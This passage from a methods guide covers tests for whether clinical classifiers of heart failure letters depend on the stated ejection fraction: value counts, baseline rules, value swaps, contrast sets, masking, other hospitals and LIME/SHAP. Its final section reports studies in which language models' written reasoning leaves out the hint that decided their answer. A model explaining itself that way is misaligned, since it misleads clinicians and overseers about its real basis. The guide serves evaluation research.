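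If hardly any values reach the model, it can't be relying on them and masking them will change nothing. This is probably what happened with the shortened letters in Amsterdam. A high count shows only that the model could use the values. Counting the two classes separately helps, because a value that appears mostly in HFrEF letters indicates the class by its presence alone.

The search can also miss values, as the pattern printed by Torri and colleagues misses "EF van 35%", so someone should read a random 100 of the letters in which the search found nothing. If none of the 100 states a value, the true share of these letters that do is probably below 3%. When a model processes letters in pieces, a break between pieces may also separate "LVEF" from "25%".

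### 2. Score a rule that uses only the value

A few lines of code can assign HFrEF to a low value, HFpEF to a high one and the most common class to letters without a value. This rule would classify Mr V. correctly. In the invented hospital used earlier, 60% of letters state a value, and it gives the right class 98% of the time. If 60% of the other patients have HFrEF, the rule's accuracy is

0.60 × 98% + 0.40 × 60% = 82.8%.

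The lookup model scored 84.8% there, only two points more than the rule. The narrative model scored 80%, less than the rule, although it does far better on letters without a value. Overall scores don't show whether a model relies on the number, so the developer should compare its answers with the rule's letter by letter. The most informative letters are those where the rule is wrong, for example because the only value comes from a scan in 2012. A model that makes the same mistakes probably relies on the number. The labels for this comparison must come from outside the text, because a program that labelled the letters from the same values would count those mistakes as correct.

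In *EarlyDx*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) used other simple baselines to judge language models that diagnose emergency patients from the records available at admission. Always predicting the three most common diagnoses gave an F1 of 0.05, and copying the diagnoses of the most similar training patient gave 0.13. Their own trained model reached 0.51, and 0.34 when they gave it only the patient's demographics and main complaint, so about two thirds of its score didn't require the test results or the history.

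### 3. Report letters with and without a value separately

Li and colleagues also divided the diagnoses by whether the record already stated them. They called a diagnosis explicit if its full title, or every important word of it, appeared in the record, and 43% were explicit. Language models not trained on the task, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, found 37% to 65% of the explicit diagnoses but only 3% to 31% of the others. The trained model found 74% of the explicit diagnoses and 56% of the others. A clinician working from the same records found 45% and 48%, so the clinician did about as well whether or not the record stated the diagnosis.

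These figures don't fit the paper's main results, where the clinician's recall for all these diagnoses is 68%. No weighted average of 45% and 48% can be that high. The two analyses may have matched diagnoses differently or used different patients. The search also counted paraphrased diagnoses as unstated, so some of the diagnoses classed as inferred were in the text in other words.

For heart failure letters, the developer splits the test set with the search from the first check and reports the score and number of letters for each group. Mr V.'s letter counts only towards the group with a value. A much lower score in the group without a value could mean that the model depends on the value, or that those patients are harder to classify. Testing a model trained on masked letters on the same group helps to tell which. If that model does well, the letters contain enough evidence and the first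 model has failed to use it. A small gap between the groups is reassuring only if both are large. For a group of 89 letters and an accuracy of 80%, the margin of error is about eight points.

### 4. Change the value and nothing else

The developer changes "25%" to "60%" in Mr V.'s letter, runs the model again and records the class and the probability. Repeating this for every letter with a value gives a flip rate, the share of letters whose predicted class changes. If the class changes for most letters, the number outweighs the rest of the text. If it changes for none and the probabilities barely change, the model makes little use of the number in these letters.

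Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025), in *DeVisE*, ran tests of this kind on eight language models without training them for the task. The models predicted whether 1,001 intensive care patients would die in hospital. The researchers then changed one vital sign at a time, such as a heart rate from 89 to 120. An average of 4.4% of the predictions changed when the admission notes otherwise kept their original wording, compared with 21.9% when the researchers reduced each note to a short list of vital signs and demographic details. The researchers suspect that the rest of the note dilutes the influence of the vital signs. A developer should therefore test the swap in whole letters, because a model that reacts strongly to "LVEF 60%" in a single sentence may react much less in a long letter.

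A model can also have a low flip rate because it predicts the same outcome for every patient. GPT-OSS-120B changed only 1.6% of its predictions on the short lists. Its accuracy of 93% and F1 of 0.48 are what a model would get by predicting survival for everyone, since 7% of patients died. Its probabilities did shift, so recording them would reveal sensitivity that can't be seen in the flip rate.

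The swap could miss a real effect in Amsterdam, where a letter's score is the highest probability among its pieces. Suppose the piece with "LVEF 25%" scores 0.90 and a piece about the patient's history scores 0.85. Changing the value might lower the first piece to 0.20, but the letter's score would fall only to 0.85. The developer therefore also needs to record the edited piece's score.

Some predictions change after almost any edit, so the test needs a harmless edit as a control. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) adds a single phrase to a case, such as a need for an interpreter, without changing any clinical facts. For Mr V., a change from 25% to 27% would serve the same purpose. If predictions flip for 5% of letters after such harmless edits and for 8% after the large change, the value itself accounts for only about three percentage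 points. The control can also reveal other problems, as in the study by Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues, where changing a patient's recorded sex or ethnicity flipped up to 23% of predictions.

Trying every ejection fraction from 15% to 70% is also useful. A model that has learned the old definition of HFrEF should change its answer near 40%, but the European guideline now puts the boundary at 50%.

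The edits themselves need checking. If the letter repeats the value in its conclusion, both mentions have to change. *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (2026) allows several changes in one edit when a record repeats a fact or directly contradicts the new version. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues used a language model to find the vital signs in the notes, then checked the notes by hand and corrected errors in about 5% of the extracted values.

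### 5. Set the value against the narrative

After the swap, Mr V.'s letter contradicts itself, because its narrative still describes a dilated heart that pumps poorly. To test whether a model relies more on the narrative or the value, the developer also needs the opposite narrative. A cardiologist could rewrite the letter to describe a normal-sized left ventricle with good function and long-standing high blood pressure, and remove the heart attack, the HFrEF drugs and the planned defibrillator. Combining each narrative with each value gives four letters. The table shows the probability of HFrEF that three invented models might give each letter.

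| Letter | Lookup model | Narrative model | Model that uses both |
|---|---|---|---|
| HFrEF narrative, 25% | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| HFrEF narrative, 60% | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| HFpEF narrative, 25% | 0.96 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| HFpEF narrative, 60% | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

All three models classify the two consistent letters correctly, so only the contradictory letters distinguish them. A cardiologist would suspect a typing error in those letters. They have no correct label, so the test measures which evidence a model relies on, not its accuracy. A narrative model might rely entirely on the phrase "poor left ventricular function", and a version of the letter in which only that phrase changes would test this.

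The two consistent letters form a contrast set, a term used by Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. Experts create a contrast set by making small, meaningful changes to a test example, usually ones that change its correct label, without looking at any model's answers. A model is consistent on a set only if it classifies every version correctly. If it is right on 90% of the originals and 80% of the edited versions, its consistency is between 70% and 80%. Gardner and colleagues built such sets for ten datasets and found scores up to 25% lower than on the original tests. About a week of one person's work produced roughly 1,000 examples.

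Contrast sets can reveal failures but can't rule them out, because a model that passes may still fail on an edit that nobody tried. In the table, the lookup model passes the contrast set perfectly. Medical letters are harder to test this way because a cardiologist who changes a patient from HFrEF to HFpEF has to rewrite most of the clues, and the result shows less about any single clue as more of them change.

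*Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) tests a more carefully controlled kind of conflict. For each of 1,050 medical cases, the researchers chose a wrong diagnosis and wrote a weak and a strong finding for it, matched in type and format. They inserted each finding early in the case, just before the decisive evidence, or just after it. Reviewers judged whether the original evidence still settled the diagnosis. A similar test on Mr V.'s letter could use a weak finding ("function hard to assess, possibly preserved") and a strong one ("LVEF 60%"). Varying the position would show whether the classifier gives a value in the history as much weight as one in the conclusion.

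Tests should also vary the wording. Zhou and colleagues planted the word "honestly" in short texts, and also tried planting one of 15 phrases with a similar meaning, such as "frankly speaking". BERT's accuracy still fell from 91% to 50% when they reversed the link between the phrases and the emotions. A model can evidently learn a shortcut from several phrases with a similar meaning, so a test that includes only "LVEF 60%" may miss a reliance on "ejection fraction of 60%".

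### 6. Retrain with masking

The developer trains a second model on masked letters and compares the two models on masked and unmasked test letters. As with other retraining tests, the result shows whether a model can classify letters without the value, but the first model may still have used it. For Mr V., the test shows whether the second model still recognises HFrEF from the heart attack, the drugs and the words "poor left ventricular function". Equal scores may mean that the narrative is sufficient, that the mask missed many values, or that the values never reached the model. The developer therefore does the count before this test, to check for the last two explanations.

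Masking words in a note can raise a classifier's accuracy. In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) trained a text classifier to identify which of 50 groups of diagnoses an emergency patient had, using summaries written with knowledge of the outcome. Accuracy rose from 49.1% to 52.5% when they replaced diagnosis names with a placeholder, because the classifier could use the placeholder as a clue. Deleting the names didn't have this effect, so they recommend deletion.

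Removing diagnosis names left most of the useful hindsight in place. Four language models without training on the task identified the right group for 25.4% of patients from information recorded at arrival and for 39.7% from the later summaries. With diagnosis names deleted, the figures fell to 21.4% and 36.1%, so the gap stayed about the same. Words such as "melena" (black stools caused by bleeding) still pointed to the diagnosis. Some of the gap is legitimate, because the arrival records lacked the doctor's own account of the patient's illness. Still, a test on masked discharge letters will make prediction on the evening of arrival look easier than it is.

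The result also depends on the measure. Zhu and colleagues first compared two classifiers by the average probability each gave to the correct diagnosis. They found no difference, although one was 13.4 points more accurate, because the classifiers' probabilities were on different scales. Cho and colleagues' model, which combined masked notes with structured data, kept a high AUC but no longer predicted any discharges at the usual threshold. The developer should compare both AUC and accuracy, and use separate letters to choose a new threshold for each model.

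### 7. Test at another hospital

A shortcut often fails on data where its link to the label is weaker. In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) trained a network to diagnose heart failure from a set of X-rays in which the condition was unusually common among patients aged 63 or over. On test patients without that skew, its AUC was 0.66. The researchers trained a second network to recognise pneumonia in an unskewed set, then retrained only its last layer on heart failure. Its AUC was 0.84. The images evidently held information that the first network did not use, although there were so few test patients that the two margins of error just overlap.

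Jabbour and colleagues point out that a correlation that holds everywhere does no harm in such a test and may improve the score. The link between a low ejection fraction and HFrEF holds everywhere by definition, so a lookup model will do well at any hospital where doctors state the value often and in familiar wording. The test is more informative at a hospital where doctors seldom state it, or when the results are split as in the third check.

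The labels should come from scans or from experts who have read the record. The 1,098 letters from VUmc, the second Amsterdam hospital, had labels from the same program as the training letters, so a cleaner test would use only the VUmc letters whose labels came from the echocardiography database. There would be about 430 of these if the share of letters with such labels is the same at VUmc as in the whole study. If Mr V. had been a patient there, his label would come from the scan result in the database, even if his letter quoted an older value.

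### How LIME and SHAP score words

LIME and SHAP both score words by removing some of them and observing how the model's output changes.

LIME makes copies of a letter, each with a random selection of words deleted. The Amsterdam study used 100 copies per letter. LIME runs the classifier on every copy, then fits a simple linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which words are present. Each word's coefficient in the linear model is its score. Copies closer to the original count for more in the fit. With the Amsterdam settings, a copy that has lost a tenth of its distinct words gets a weight of 0.98, one that has lost half gets 0.50, and one that has lost nine tenths gets 0.02. For a letter with 400 different words, LIME has to estimate 400 scores from 100 copies, so another run may produce different scores. In the Amsterdam study, LIME kept only the ten highest-scoring words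 per letter.

SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a way of dividing a payoff among players in game theory. A word's score is the average change in the prediction when that word is added, across all possible orders of adding the words. Suppose a model gives Mr V. a 0.5 probability of HFrEF without the words "poor" and "25%", and 0.9 with either or both. Adding "25%" first raises the probability by 0.4, but adding it after "poor" changes nothing, so its score is the average, 0.2. The score of "poor" is also 0.2. Thirty words allow more than a billion combinations, so SHAP approximates the calculation by grouping neighbouring tokens.

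This example also shows why such scores don't predict the effect of masking. Deleting either word alone leaves the prediction at 0.9, although both words have positive scores. Both methods also run the classifier on text full of gaps, so part of each score may reflect the classifier's reaction to unfamiliar input.

The scores are more useful for finding cues to test. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) uses SHAP to choose which words to mask, as Cho and colleagues did, but acknowledges that a model may infer the masked content from the surrounding text. In the Amsterdam study, LIME's list of words for HFpEF includes "ef", and one interpretable model's list includes "ejectie fractie", a two-word spelling that the printed search pattern misses. A developer could delete these words from the letters and see whether the predictions change.

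### Comparing explanations with clinicians' highlights

Two clinicians highlighted evidence for and against each patient's class in 20 of the Amsterdam letters. They worked in four batches, and after each one the team resolved disagreements and expanded the guidelines. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, rose from 0.21 in the first batch to 0.38 in the last. The researchers then compared the agreed highlights with the words each method had scored highly.

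The Aug-Linear models, which give every phrase a visible weight, agreed with the clinicians at an average kappa of 0.25, compared with 0.11 for LIME and SHAP applied to the BERT-type models. To calculate kappa, the researchers had to convert scores into categories, counting a score above 0.2 as evidence for the class and one below −0.3 as evidence against it. These cutoffs are somewhat arbitrary, but Aug-Linear also scored higher on Kendall's tau, which compares rankings without cutoffs (0.23 against 0.05).

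The 0.38 is a rough guide to what a method could achieve, since even two cardiology specialists often marked different words. It is based on only six letters and a lenient rule for matching the clinicians' highlights.

Phrase length explains some of Aug-Linear's advantage. Clinicians highlight groups of words, and the best Aug-Linear models score phrases of up to three words, whereas LIME and SHAP score single words or parts of words. The clinicians and researchers judged each method's 30 top-ranked items. They found 13 and 17 relevant for the two Aug-Linear models with phrases, but only 8 and 5 when the same models used single words. They found 5 relevant for LIME and 1 for SHAP. SHAP's list includes the Dutch words for "English", "daughter" and "page". The classifier may have used such words, or averaging scores over 100 letters may have given too much weight to rare ones.

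Agreement with clinicians cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because it measures whether an explanation looks medically sensible. The clinicians knew each patient's class and marked what ought to matter. If a classifier relied on the name of the ward, an accurate explanation would highlight the ward and match the clinicians' marks poorly. A method that highlighted every heart-related term, whatever the classifier did, would match them better. The comparison also varies both the explanation method and the model being explained, since Aug-Linear's explanations describe Aug-Linear, while those of LIME and SHAP describe another model that may rely on other words.

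*Would this change your answer?* (2026) proposes a more direct test, which treats an explanation of a language model's behaviour as a hypothesis. Each claim is that a particular edit to the prompt will change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers make the edit and count the claim as true if the rate changes by 50 points or more, and false if it changes by 15 or less. For Mr V.'s letter, an explanation that highlights "25%" should let a reader predict what happens when the number changes to 60%.

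### A language model's written reasoning

A language model that classifies letters from a prompt can also explain its answer, but the explanation may leave out the cue that decided it. For example, the model might cite Mr V.'s heart attack and drugs as its reasons for answering HFrEF, yet change its answer when only the ejection fraction in the letter changes.

*Lie to Me* (2026) tests reasoning models by adding a hint to a question and examining what they write before they answer. Other language models judge whether the written reasoning depends on the hint, and they must answer no if it mentions the hint only to dismiss it or check it independently. By this standard, "the LVEF is 60%, so this is HFpEF" would count as relying on the cue, while "the LVEF is 60%, but the rest of the letter suggests HFrEF" would not. The judges see only the first 4,000 characters of the reasoning, so they can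 miss a later mention. They also assess only the stated reason. Finding out whether the hint changed the answer requires a comparison with the same question without it.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) instead has the model make the smallest realistic change to a case that would change the answer, then answer the new version. In a question about the dose of the blood thinner heparin, doubling the patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg correctly doubled the dose from 1,500 to 3,000 units. In an invalid attempt, the model changed the patient's sex and the answer stayed the same, but an automated judge still gave the edit full marks for plausibility. If a model changes Mr V.'s "25%" to "60%" when asked for an HFpEF version, it can identify the number as decisive. But its instructions already include the answer the edit should produce, so the developer should submit the edited letter in a new session, without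 those instructions or the earlier answer.
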